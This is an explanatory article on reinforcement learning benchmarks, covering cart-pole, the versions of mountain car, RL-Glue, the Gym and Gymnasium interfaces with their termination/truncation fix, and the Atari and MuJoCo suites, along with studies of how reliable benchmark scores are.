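# Benchmark Environments and Standard Datasets in Reinforcement Learning

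## What a reinforcement learning benchmark is

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that researchers use to compare learning algorithms. Most of the tasks are simulations, such as old video games, robots with simulated joints, and 3D mazes. Some benchmarks instead supply recorded behaviour, which the algorithm learns from without acting. When a paper reports that a new method beats an old one, the evidence is usually a table of benchmark scores.

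In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the field's standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto distinguish reinforcement learning from the more familiar supervised learning, in which a program studies examples that a person has labelled with the right answer. A reinforcement learner is not given right answers and has to find out by trial which actions bring reward. Each action may affect the next reward, the situations that follow and the rewards available in them. These conditions make the learner hard to train and to evaluate.

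### Cart-pole, step by step

In the cart-pole task, a pole is attached by a free hinge to a cart that runs along a track, and the goal is to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) described the version that researchers still use. The current specification is on the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, in the documentation for Gymnasium, a widely used library of such tasks.

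One program, the *environment*, simulates the cart and the pole, and another, the *agent*, decides how to push the cart. At each step the environment passes the agent an *observation*, which in cart-pole is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent returns an *action*, 0 to push left or 1 to push right. The environment then computes how the cart and pole have moved and returns a new observation and a *reward*, a single number that in cart-pole is +1 for every step. The loop runs until the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

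One such run is an *episode*, and the total reward collected in it is the *return*. In cart-pole, the return is the number of steps the agent lasted, up to 500, and the specification sets the threshold for success at 475. An older version of the task stopped after 200 steps, so a flawless agent scores 200 on that version and 500 on the newer one. The environment resets before each episode, drawing each of the four numbers at random from between −0.05 and 0.05.

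An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick its actions. "Push towards the side to which the pole leans" is a policy. So is pushing at random, as the sample agent does in the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* guide until the pole falls over. The agent learns by changing its policy in response to rewards, which involves a dilemma that supervised learning does not have. The agent collects reward by repeating what has worked, but it can only find something better by trying actions that may fail.

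Many algorithms learn by estimating the *value* of each situation, meaning the return to expect from there onwards. White (2006), in *A Standard Benchmarking System for Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis from the University of Alberta, gives the basic update and describes it as "updating a guess with a guess":

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Suppose the agent has just moved from situation s to situation s′ and received reward r. The program shifts its estimate for s part of the way towards the sum of r and its estimate for s′. The learning rate α, which sets how far the estimate shifts, is a *hyperparameter*, a setting that the researcher chooses before training. A typical algorithm has many hyperparameters, and someone has to find values that work.

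The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The discounted return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, later rewards count for more. If cart-pole had no time limit, a perfect agent's plain total would be infinite, but with γ at 0.99 its discounted return would be 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. Algorithms usually train on the discounted return while benchmark tables report the plain total, so algorithms are not ranked on exactly the quantity they maximise.

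The choice of reward also matters, even in a task this small. In their third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto describe two reward schemes for pole-balancing. One gives +1 for each step without failure, and the other gives 0 until the pole falls and then −1. With discounting, the second scheme penalizes a late failure less than an early one, so both schemes favour keeping the pole up as long as possible. Without discounting, the second scheme gives almost no guidance, because an agent that fails at step 10 and one that fails at step 490 both score −1. Gymnasium offers both schemes and uses the first by default.

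Chance also affects a run through the random starting position, the actions an agent tries at random, and, if the policy is a neural network, the network's initial weights. Programs draw their random numbers from a generator that starts from a number called the *seed*. A run with the same seed and the same software should repeat exactly. Researchers use several seeds to get independent runs of one algorithm.

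### The Markov decision process

The mathematical model behind the loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of rewards and one function:

p(s′, r | s, a)

This is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ and returns reward r, given that it was in state s and the agent took action a. The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on s and a, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects the future. Cart-pole's four numbers meet that condition because, together with the push, they determine what happens next.

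Without the two velocities, the agent would not have the full state. A still photograph of a tilted pole does not show which way it is swinging, so an agent that received only photographs would have to remember earlier ones to tell. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, the environment still has a full state, but the agent receives only an observation that depends on it. Most benchmark tasks are partially observable, so researchers who build benchmarks tend to speak of observations rather than states.

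Whoever sets the task decides where to draw the line between agent and environment. Sutton and Barto's rule is that anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, including a robot's own motors and the calculation of the reward. But the line can still be drawn in many places. For a car, the actions could be movements of the pedals and the wheel, torques on the tyres, or choices of where to drive. Each choice gives a different MDP, so two researchers who both report results on "driving" may be studying different tasks.

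### No hidden test set

In supervised learning, a benchmark can be a data file. The example White followed was the machine learning repository of the University of California, Irvine (UCI), a free online collection of datasets. A researcher downloads a dataset, trains an algorithm on some of the examples and measures its accuracy on the rest. Everyone has the same data, and the file format settles most questions of procedure.

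For an agent that learns by acting, the environment has to be a running program, because what the agent observes depends on what it did. A file could not store the outcome of every possible sequence of actions, since even cart-pole, with two actions and 500 steps, allows 2⁵⁰⁰ sequences of pushes. The agent also produces its own training data, so a bad policy produces bad data. For example, an agent whose pole always falls within ten steps gathers no experience of a pole that has stood for a hundred. Two algorithms on the same benchmark may therefore learn from very different data, and their scores partly measure how well they find good data.

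The second difference is that researchers normally score an agent in the environment in which it trained. In *OpenAI Gym*, the paper that introduced Gymnasium's predecessor, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) contrast this with supervised learning contests, where the organisers hide the correct outputs from the contestants. They judged that the equivalent in reinforcement learning, running every contestant's code on a collection of unseen environments, would take too much computation. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, had proposed a less demanding approach for Atari games, in which researchers tune an algorithm on a few games and test it on others.

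*Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) argues that the missing test set matters because designers can overfit their agents to the benchmark environment. It accepts that the agent itself cannot simply memorise a dataset, since a simulator produces endless new episodes, and that a high score on those episodes is evidence that the agent can do the task. But a designer with unlimited access to the simulator can try any number of learning rates, starting values and ways of encoding the observation, and learns more with each trial about the environment that will later be used for evaluation. In the extreme case, the designer writes the best policy for a familiar task into the program, which then beats every competitor that learns, without learning anything itself.

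Whiteson and colleagues assume that designers mostly bias their algorithms toward a benchmark unintentionally. They allow that results on a single environment can be meaningful if designers try in good faith to ignore what they know about it. But readers can't check this from the results, because an improved score may come from a better learning method or from a designer who knows the task better. Later work distinguished a trained policy overfitting the particular levels it trained on from an algorithm overfitting the benchmark.

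### Five versions of mountain car

Before about 2013, researchers who named the same task were often running different versions of it. White documented this for mountain car, which Andrew Moore had introduced in 1990. In this task, a car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to climb straight out, so it has to back up the opposite slope first to gain momentum. Researchers called it a standard test problem, but a brief search found five software packages for it, and only two matched.

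| Package | Where the car starts | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton | At random | −1 per step until the car passes the top, at any speed |
| Massachusetts repository | As in Sutton's | As in Sutton's |
| Osnabrück (CLS²) | Bottom of the valley, at rest | 0 until the goal, then an amount that depends on speed |
| Wingate | Middle of the valley, rolling slightly backwards | +1 if the car stops at the top, otherwise 0 |
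| Szepesvári | Middle of the valley, small random speed | +1 past the top, −1 for leaving at the far end, a speed-dependent amount for slowing just below the top, otherwise 0 |

These differences matter. A policy that drives over the crest at full speed solves Sutton's version but earns nothing in Wingate's, where the car has to stop at the top. A reward of −1 per step also penalizes delay from the first episode, whereas a reward given only at the goal provides no information until the learner reaches the goal by chance.

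The papers were no better. White checked a handful of well-known ones and found four that neither described the car's dynamics formally nor cited a source for them. Some reported the average number of steps to the goal, while others plotted the learned values, which don't show which method did better. One 1996 paper compared its results directly with those of a 1995 paper, although neither stated which version of the problem it had used. The survey is small and covers only mountain car, but this was one of the field's most popular tasks, so there is little reason to think that papers on obscure tasks were any better.

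### RL-Glue and the competitions

As a remedy, White proposed a protocol, a fixed set of function calls through which any agent could run in any environment. Tanner and White (2009) published the mature software in *RL-Glue*. The software divides an experiment into an agent program, an environment program and an experiment program that sets how many episodes to run and what to measure, and it passes messages between them. At the start of an episode, RL-Glue gets the first observation from the environment and passes it to the agent, which returns an action. RL-Glue passes the action to the environment, receives a reward and a new observation, and repeats the exchange until the environment signals the end of the episode. The order of calls is the same for every agent and task.

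The programs could communicate over a network connection, so an agent written in Java could run in an environment written in C++. The software also supported Python, Lisp and Matlab. White had learned from earlier attempts that this flexibility mattered. Sutton had written a common interface in 1995, but White writes that the community "seemed reluctant to embrace" a standard at the time. Later systems tied their users to one programming language or made them describe experiments in a configuration file. Keeping the programs separate also helped prevent cheating, since an agent could otherwise read the environment's hidden variables, or a contestant could edit the experiment to make the problem easier.

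*The First Annual Reinforcement Learning Competition* (White) announced an event for December 2006 that would include a pentathlon and be larger than the two competitive meetings the community had already held. The organisers cited data mining, planning and robot football as fields where regular competitions had advanced research. *Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition* (Whiteson, Tanner and White, 2010) describes a later round with six problems and an evaluation method redesigned to favour agents that learn robustly over agents that fit one setting.

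In a helicopter task from these competitions, for example, the agent had to hover close to a fixed point in an unknown wind that changed from trial to trial. A policy tuned to one wind would do badly in the next, so the agent had to adapt in flight. Whiteson and colleagues generalised the idea by proposing that test environments be drawn from a distribution. In the strictest form of their proposal, the distribution is secret and designers get only a few samples for tuning, which amounts to a hidden test set. This requires a neutral party to run everyone's code and guard the secret, which is feasible for a contest that ends on a known date. Comparing papers published years apart would require keeping the secret for all that time. Whiteson and colleagues thought this probably infeasible, and everyday research continued to use public environments.

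Researchers had made two claims about benchmarks before the large modern suites existed. White held that shared tasks make results comparable and speed up a field. The mountain car survey directly supports the first part, since results on four different tasks cannot be compared. The second part rested on analogies with computer hardware and with the UCI repository, which White considered partly responsible for the revival of supervised learning, but nobody had measured such an effect in reinforcement learning. The opposing claim is that shared tasks reward researchers for fitting the tasks. In *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues complained that many published results came from a very small set of environments and showed the best settings that ad hoc tuning had found. Both claims can be true, and a higher score on a shared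 task does not show how much of the gain comes from progress and how much from fitting the task. Separating the two requires results on tasks that the designer did not have while building the algorithm.

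## Gym and the shared programming interface

OpenAI released Gym in April 2016 to deal with much the same problem for which White had proposed a common protocol ten years earlier. In its announcement, OpenAI said the field was slowed because papers used slightly different versions of the same task, as White had found with mountain car. It said researchers also lacked a large and varied collection of tasks, comparable to the ImageNet collection of labelled images in supervised learning, and that existing collections were often hard to set up. Gym was a Python library of small textbook tasks, Atari games, the board game Go, simulated robots, and exercises such as adding long numbers. A program could run all of them with the same few commands.

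### One episode in code

Gym's interface rests on two functions, `reset` and `step`. This is one episode of cart-pole as a researcher would have written it in 2016, with `policy` standing for whatever rule the agent uses:

```
env = make("CartPole-v0")
observation = env.reset()
total = 0
done = False
while not done:
    action = policy(observation)
    observation, reward, done, info = env.step(action)
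    total = total + reward
```

The first line looks up the task by name and builds the environment. `reset` draws a starting state and returns the first observation. `step` carries out one action and is the only call that advances the simulation. It returns the new observation, the reward, a true-or-false flag `done` that marks the end of the episode, and `info`, which contains extra details. When the loop stops, `total` holds the return.

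Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, the paper on Gym's successor, match the two functions to the parts of a partially observable Markov decision process:

reset: draw s from μ, return an observation from O(s)

step(a): draw s′ from T(s, a), return an observation from O(s′) and the reward R(s, a, s′)

Here μ is the distribution of starting states, T gives the probabilities of the next state, O turns a state into an observation and R computes the reward. The state itself stays inside the environment. This suits agents that learn by acting, but it is awkward for planning algorithms, which need to compute what would follow from states other than the current one. Gymnasium therefore offers a second, less common interface that exposes the state and each of these functions separately.

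Every environment also declares an *action space* and an *observation space*, which describe the valid actions and the form of the observations. Cart-pole's action space is `Discrete`, a choice between two integers, and its observation space is a `Box`, an array of four real numbers. Other spaces hold text or on/off switches, and a programmer can combine several into one, such as a camera image with a robot's joint angles. A learning program can read these declarations and build a neural network with the right number of inputs and outputs, so the same code runs on cart-pole and on a walking robot.

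A *wrapper* is a layer around an environment that changes its inputs or outputs but keeps the `reset` and `step` methods. Some wrappers turn colour images grey, limit rewards to a fixed range or repeat the agent's last action at random. Researchers can stack wrappers because a wrapped environment is itself an environment. Wrappers can change how hard a task is, but the task's name doesn't show which ones a researcher added. Gym adds the `TimeLimit` wrapper by default, which ends an episode after a set number of steps.

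### No interface for agents

RL-Glue had specified both the agent program and the environment program, but Brockman and colleagues specified only the environment, for the user's convenience. Some algorithms learn a little after every step, while others gather a batch of experience before updating the policy, and an agent interface built for one style would hinder the other. In Gym, the researcher writes the loop and can organize the agent's code freely. However, Gym has no control over what the learning code does with the four values it receives, which later mattered a great deal for `done`.

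Each task's name ends in a version number, which the developers promised to raise whenever the task changed. The 200-step cart-pole is CartPole-v0 and the 500-step one is CartPole-v1, so the full name identifies which one a paper used. The mountain car papers of the 1990s had no such label. Later maintainers continued the practice. Farama Foundation's *Gym Release Notes* list new versions in 2021 of FrozenLake, after a fault in its rewards, and of Pendulum, after a fault in its physics. In April 2026, Taxi moved to version 4 because its rain option had not behaved as documented, according to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*.

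Brockman and colleagues also wanted papers to report two numbers per task. *Final performance* is the average reward per episode once learning is over. *Sample complexity* is the amount of experience the algorithm needed, for instance the number of episodes before its average reward passed a threshold, which might be 90% of what a very heavily trained agent achieves. They called these thresholds ad hoc. They wanted both numbers because anyone with enough computing power can raise final performance, so a table of final scores partly reflects how much computing power each group had. Sample complexity is also incomplete, because it counts only the episodes of one training run and omits those the researcher used to find settings that make the algorithm learn fast.

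### What became of the scoreboards

Gym's website had a scoreboard for every environment, to which users uploaded results. OpenAI did not want a contest, because people can overfit or hand-craft a solution to a particular task, and what matters for research is how general the technique is. Brockman and colleagues warned that, without a hidden test set, someone has to check whether an algorithm has overfitted to its test problems, for example through tuning. They asked each user for a write-up with the algorithm, its settings and a link to the code so that other users could reproduce and judge the result, a process they called peer review.

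The scoreboard site lasted less than two years. According to the notes for Gym 0.9.6, dated 1 February 2018, the developers deleted the scoreboard code "since site doesn't exist anymore". OpenAI's *Leaderboard*, a wiki page that anyone can edit, replaced the site.

The entries on that page are hard to compare. The mountain car table ranks users by how many episodes their agent needed before it solved the task, and the top entry is 0 because the user supplied a ready-made policy. This is the extreme case that Whiteson and colleagues had described, though here the user disclosed it. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the best score is 7,920, from episodes of 2,000 steps. The usual limit is 1,000, and the next user, who scored 7,197, did not mention using a longer one. An agent that collects reward at every step can roughly double its total when episodes are twice as long.

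In the car racing table, one user's score of 901 is just above the 900 points that count as solving the task. According to a note beside it, the user had added extra reward to help training and left it in when measuring the result. The note's writer retested the published model and got 820. The write-ups could therefore do what Brockman and colleagues hoped, since the open code made the error possible to find. But the check depended on a volunteer, and several entries have no write-up to check.

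### Gymnasium

OpenAI put few resources into Gym after releasing it, and by late 2020 nobody maintained it. In early 2021, OpenAI handed control to a group of volunteers who had built PettingZoo, a similar library for tasks with several agents. They found that Gym often failed to install correctly. In October 2022, the group announced itself as a nonprofit, the Farama Foundation (2022), and moved further work to a copy of the library called Gymnasium, which an up-to-date program could adopt by changing one line. By then Gym had passed 43 million installations, and more than 32,000 projects on GitHub used it.

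Environments need much more of this upkeep than datasets of labelled images do, because they are software and stop running when operating systems and programming languages change. If each laboratory repaired its own copy, the copies would diverge, and the field would again have several versions of the same environment, as it once had five of mountain car.

The biggest change the new maintainers made was to split `done` into two flags. Gymnasium calls it *termination* when something in the task ends the episode, such as the pole falling, and *truncation* when time runs out while the pole is still up. The old flag was true in both cases. An entry in `info` distinguished the two, but the documentation did not explain it and most users did not know about it.

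The difference matters to any algorithm that updates a guess with a guess, because it changes the target of the update, r + γV(s′). After a fall there is no more reward to come, so V(s′) is 0 and the target is just r. At a time limit the agent could have gone on collecting. Take a reward of 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99 and an agent that never drops the pole, so that the next state is worth 100:

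- Treating the cut as a truncation, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.
- Treating the cut as a real ending, the target is 1.

In code the error is a single word. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives both forms, in essence these:

```
wrong:  target = reward + gamma * (1 - done) * next_value
right:  target = reward + gamma * (1 - terminated) * next_value
```

The mistake also affects estimates for earlier steps. The agent doesn't observe the time, so a balanced pole looks the same at step 500 as at step 50, and the estimate becomes an average of contradictory targets. If all balanced states look alike and one target in 500 is wrong, the estimate settles where V = 1 + 0.99 × (499/500) × V, which is about 83 when it should be 100. With a limit of 200 steps, it settles at about 67.

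Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how mishandled time limits harm simulated robots trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. They trained Walker2d and the one-legged Hopper on short episodes, then let the robots continue past the training limit. PPO with the correct target did much better than standard PPO. With training episodes of only 200 steps, the corrected version learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours. Mishandled limits can also hurt an agent more as it improves, because a robot that no longer falls reaches the limit more often. Pardo and colleagues note that standard agents often do fairly well anyway, for instance when the limit is so long that they hardly ever reach it.

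### When the time limit is part of the task

Reaching a limit that is part of the task counts as a termination. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the episode terminates at the finish line, the agent loses nothing when its car would crash just beyond it. But if the episode is only truncated there, the agent should drive more slowly and safely, as though the race continued.

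When a time limit is part of the task, the agent's observations leave out part of the state unless they show how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues demonstrate this with a game in which the agent can stay put for a reward of 0 or jump once for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 at every further step. The best plan is to jump at the last step, but an agent that can't observe the time can't learn that plan, and the best it can do is never jump. Gymnasium has a wrapper that adds the current time step to the observation.

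A Hopper agent that could observe the time remaining in its 300-step episodes learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This gained distance, but the robot would have fallen had the simulation continued. Benchmark tables normally add up reward only until the time limit, so the dive raises the agent's score. An agent trained with the truncation target also optimizes for reward after the limit, which these tables don't measure. Which agent is better depends on whether the robot needs to remain standing after the limit.

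### A change meant to break old programs

It is uncertain how common the error was. According to the July 2022 release notes, a majority of deep reinforcement learning implementations had it, but the evidence in Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* is thinner. The developers searched Google for tutorials on the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm that learns values, and found that only one of the top four handled time limits correctly. Four tutorials are too few to show that most implementations had the error, though beginners copy tutorials like these.

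The developers considered hiding the extra information inside `done`, so that existing programs would keep working. They rejected this because existing programs would also have kept the error, and nobody would have had a reason to look for it. Another proposal was to return the discount factor, as the interface behind the one correct tutorial does. That had a similar drawback, and it would have put part of the solution method into the environment, which Gym had always avoided. Since version 0.26, in September 2022, `step` has returned five values:

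```
observation, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
```

A program that expects four values from `step` now stops with an error, but its author can fix the error and still confuse truncation with termination. Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* sets `done = terminated or truncated` to decide when to leave the loop, which is right for that purpose. Anyone who then uses `done` in the learning target repeats the old mistake.

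Running many copies of an environment at once for speed creates another source of error. Each copy resets automatically when its episode ends, so the others need not wait. In older versions, the observation returned at that point was already the first of the next episode, and the program had to retrieve the last one from `info` to compute V(s′). Programmers often skipped this step and assumed that episodes always ended by termination, never by truncation. Gymnasium 1.0, released in October 2024, delayed the reset by one step, and version 1.1 restored the old behaviour as an option because some users needed it.

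### Behind the task's name

A shared interface specifies the order of calls, the format of the data and how the end of an episode is signalled. The physics and reward formula behind a task's name can change while the interface stays the same. Gym's robot tasks run on MuJoCo, a separate physics simulator. In *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, a GitHub thread, users reported that the contact forces in the Ant and Humanoid tasks were zero with MuJoCo 2.0. Those forces enter the reward, so the reward differed between simulator versions under the same task name, and two papers that report results on "Ant-v2" may have used different rewards. Another user, JamesKCS (2022), took 10 million random steps in Ant-v2 and found that 84 of the observation values stayed at zero.

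Strict versioning can also preserve faults. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* lists errors that survived until version 5. One task gave its bonus for being "healthy" at every step, even when the robot was unhealthy. One robot had a friction value of 0.9 on its right foot and 1.9 on its left. Results on that robot were comparable with one another because everyone used the same model, but algorithms were partly learning to walk with unequal friction on the two feet. Gymnasium still includes version 4, and a companion package has versions 2 and 3, so that researchers can reproduce older work. To compare a new algorithm with published ones, a researcher has to run it on the old task, faults included, or rerun the old algorithms on the new task.

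## The task suites: Atari, MuJoCo and DeepMind Lab

The same `reset` and `step` commands can run an Atari game or a simulated robot, but an algorithm built for one may be unable to run on the other. The Arcade Learning Environment, the MuJoCo robot tasks and DeepMind Lab show how much tasks can differ. All three date from the early years of deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks choose actions or estimate values. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning environments, places them in the era before 2018. Researchers still publish results on at least the first two.

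### Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) runs Atari 2600 games on an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware of the 1977 home console. Bellemare and colleagues wanted to measure general competence, and they set three criteria for the tasks. The tasks should be varied enough to support a claim of generality, each should be interesting enough to represent situations that arise in practice, and an independent party should have made them, so that researchers can't design tasks that happen to suit their own methods. Atari games fit these criteria well because companies released more than 500 of them, including shooters, puzzles and sports games, and made them for people to play.

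By default, the agent observes one game screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, in up to 128 colours. It has 18 actions, which are the joystick's nine positions with or without the button pressed. The reward is usually the change in the game's score since the last frame, and the episode ends when the game does. The agent receives no description of the rules or of the objects on the screen.

Different games test different abilities. In Seaquest, the agent has to pick up a swimmer and surface before its air runs out, so it must plan well over a second ahead. Tennis requires fairly elaborate behaviour before the first positive reward. Bellemare and colleagues thought that Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player climbs and jumps between platforms, needed high-level planning far beyond the methods they had.

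Their first learning agents estimated values from hand-designed features of the screen, such as which colours appeared where. After 5,000 training episodes, these agents beat simple policies, such as random play or always taking one action, in 40 of 55 games. In Zaxxon, for example, the best learner averaged 3,365 points, compared with 820 for a person who had never played Atari games. But in Tennis the best policy was to do nothing, because not playing avoided losing points.

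ALE can also save and restore the console's state, so a planning program can try out moves before choosing one. In Asterix, such a program averaged 290,700 points, while the best learner averaged 987. The planner had an unfair advantage because it used a perfect copy of the game and took about 15 seconds over each move, but its score shows that the learners scored far below what was possible.

The Atari suite favoured algorithms that learn the value of each action, such as DQN, because with only 18 actions a neural network can estimate every value and the agent can choose the action with the highest value. Learning from pixels also favoured convolutional networks, which are designed for images. Because the emulator can run at up to 6,000 frames per second, researchers could use algorithms that need a lot of experience. A standard training run is 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous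 play at the console's normal speed. The emulator alone could produce that many frames in about nine hours.

Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, still counts independence among ALE's strengths, because professional designers made the games for human enjoyment. However, researchers decided how to turn the games into reinforcement learning tasks. ALE replaced the continuous paddle control of the original Pong and Breakout with a few discrete moves. In Phoenix, several joystick positions do the same thing, so most libraries reduce the 18 actions to 8. Castro found that reducing the action set can greatly affect scores. The suite was still in use in 2026, when *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* reported experiments on 56 of the games.

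### Simulated robots

In the best-known MuJoCo tasks, a robot has to move forward. The robots include the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, HalfCheetah (a flat, two-legged runner), the four-legged Ant, and Humanoid, which is shaped roughly like a person. The agent receives numbers such as joint angles and velocities instead of a picture, and each action is a list of torques, one for each powered joint.

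Hopper, for instance, consists of a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, joined by three hinges. Its reward in Gym has three parts:

reward = bonus for staying upright + forward speed − cost of large torques

The episode ends early if the robot topples over. These tasks test balance and the coordination of joints. They need little memory because the observation contains most of the state. The agent gets a reward at every step, so it doesn't have to search long for one.

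A torque can be any number within a range, so the agent can't list all its actions and compare their values as it can in an Atari game. The tasks therefore favoured algorithms that adjust the policy directly, such as PPO. Many of these are *actor-critic* methods, which train both a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic), and use the critic to improve the actor.

The DeepMind Control Suite also runs on MuJoCo and has similar robots, but it scores them differently. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and an episode normally lasts 1,000 steps even if the robot falls, so the return can't exceed 1,000. Nobody knows the highest possible return in the Gym tasks. The Control Suite's fixed scale makes it easy to average over tasks, and *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) divides each return by 1,000.

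### Random search on the MuJoCo tasks

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, looked for the simplest method that could solve the Gym robot tasks. They used no neural network. Their policies were linear, meaning that each torque is a weighted sum of the observed numbers, so a policy for Hopper consists of three weighted sums. Training works as follows:

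1. Set all the weights to zero.
2. Draw several random sets of changes to the weights.
3. For each set, run one episode with the changes added and one with them subtracted.
4. Shift the weights towards the changes that earned more when added, and away from those that earned more when subtracted.

In symbols, the update is

M ← M + (α / bσ) Σ (r₊ − r₋) δ

where M is the table of weights, δ is one set of random changes, and r₊ and r₋ are the returns of its two episodes. The sum runs over the b sets used in the update, α is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of their returns. The method uses only each episode's total reward and ignores which step earned it.

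The basic method is at least 50 years old, and Mania and colleagues added three refinements. They divided each update by σ, the standard deviation of the returns, because returns vary far more late in training, when a small change in the weights can make a well-trained Humanoid fall early. They also rescaled the observations so that each had equal influence, without which they could not train Humanoid at all. Lastly, they ignored sets of weight changes when neither of the episodes used to test them had a high return.

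They then counted how many episodes the method needed to reach a given return and compared this with published figures for trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a neural network method that preceded PPO:

| Task | Return to reach | Random search, episodes | TRPO, episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,120 | 1,973 | 10,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,430 | 1,707 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 4,390 | 24,000 | 14,250 |
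| Ant | 3,580 | 20,800 | 73,500 |

On Humanoid, the best linear policy averaged about 11,600, the highest return then reported. But random search scored lower than other methods in some comparisons. After 10 million steps on HalfCheetah, it reached 5,024, while soft actor-critic (SAC), a newer neural network method, reached about 11,500. After one million steps on Walker2d, it reached 894, while PPO reached about 3,500.

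The comparisons are rough because Mania and colleagues read some of the rival scores off other papers' graphs and chose their own method's settings using the same three seeds on which they reported these results. On 100 new seeds, the method succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% of the time on Walker2d. Their main finding, that linear policies can earn high returns on all of these tasks, doesn't depend on which method wins. A high return is therefore not evidence that an algorithm can train a neural network to do something a much simpler policy could not.

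They also found that a robot can earn a high return without walking. Gym's Humanoid earns 5 points for every step it stays up, so a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps earns nearly 5,000. Earlier papers had used returns of 2,500 and 5,280 as thresholds for success. A robot that stands still passes the lower threshold, and one that falls forward at the very end can score above 5,000.

The bonus even hindered random search, which tended to find policies that stood still. Mania and colleagues therefore removed it during training and put it back for the final scores. They improved their result by using their knowledge of the benchmark's reward, a practice Whiteson and colleagues had warned about.

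Some of the trained Humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Benjamin Recht concluded that the benchmarks seem to be "more about taking advantage of simulation approximations" than about learning to walk sensibly. The odd gaits are consistent with that but don't prove it, because a strange gait can still be physically possible. Testing the policies in a more accurate simulator or on a real robot would provide better evidence.

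### Two versions of Hopper

If Hopper scores reflect a general ability to control legged robots, an algorithm that does well on one version of Hopper should do well on another. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) tested this in *Can we hop in general?* using the Gym and Control Suite versions. In the Control Suite version, the robot has an extra joint in its torso, the agent receives no reward while the robot lies on the ground, and the episode continues after a fall. They also tested a third version, Gym's Hopper without the rule that ends the episode after a fall.

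They trained each algorithm from scratch on each version, with 30 seeds. Three of the algorithms, SAC, MBPO and ALM, learn from reward. MBPO and ALM are also *model-based*, which means they learn to predict how the environment will respond and use the predictions in training. On Gym's Hopper, the model-based methods did as well as SAC or better. On the Control Suite's version, SAC struggled and the model-based methods earned no reward, so the ranking of the three depends on the suite.

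The rule about falling explains only part of this. When Voelcker and colleagues removed it from Gym's version, MBPO performed poorly, but SAC and ALM scored about as well as before. They did not isolate the effects of the extra joint and the different reward.

The fourth algorithm, DIAYN, learns a set of skills without any reward from the task. A second network predicts which skill the agent is using from the robot's state, and the agent learns to make the skills easy to tell apart. In the original work, DIAYN learned a variety of hops and other movements on Gym's Hopper. On the Control Suite's version, the robot moved into a different pose for each skill and stayed there. Distinct poses are easy to recognise, and with no penalty for falling, the agent had no reason to keep moving. The varied movement in Gym therefore came partly from Gym's rule for ending episodes, and not only from the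 algorithm.

Few researchers care about Hopper for its own sake. They use it as evidence about a wider class of problems, so it matters that the results did not generalize even to another one-legged robot, although the two Hoppers' different bodies and rewards make this unsurprising.

One limit of the study is that Voelcker and colleagues deliberately chose algorithms first published on Gym and used settings from the original papers or standard code. The model-based methods still did poorly after some further tuning, though a longer search might have helped. Another model-based method, TD-MPC2, does well on the Control Suite's Hopper, so the failure is not common to all methods that learn a model. The study also covers only one robot, so it doesn't show how often rankings change between suites.

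### What an easy task can still show

These two studies weaken the case for ranking algorithms by their MuJoCo scores, but an easy task can still expose a broken method. If a linear policy can make Hopper hop, an algorithm that fails probably has a programming error, bad settings or a real weakness. Failure is much more informative than success, since many methods succeed. For example, the model-based methods' zero on the Control Suite revealed a dependence on the task's details that good Gym scores had hidden.

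Mania and colleagues themselves wanted more simple tasks. They recommended the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory in which the next state is

x′ = Ax + Bu + noise

Here x is the state, u is the action, and the controller has to keep both small. If researchers know A and B, they can compute the best controller exactly and tell how far an algorithm is from the optimum, which they can't do on Hopper.

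Their test problem had only three state variables, which drift slowly away from zero unless corrected. Random search found nearly optimal controllers, but a method that estimated A and B from data and then calculated the controller from them needed orders of magnitude less experience. Random search's MuJoCo scores had not shown this inefficiency.

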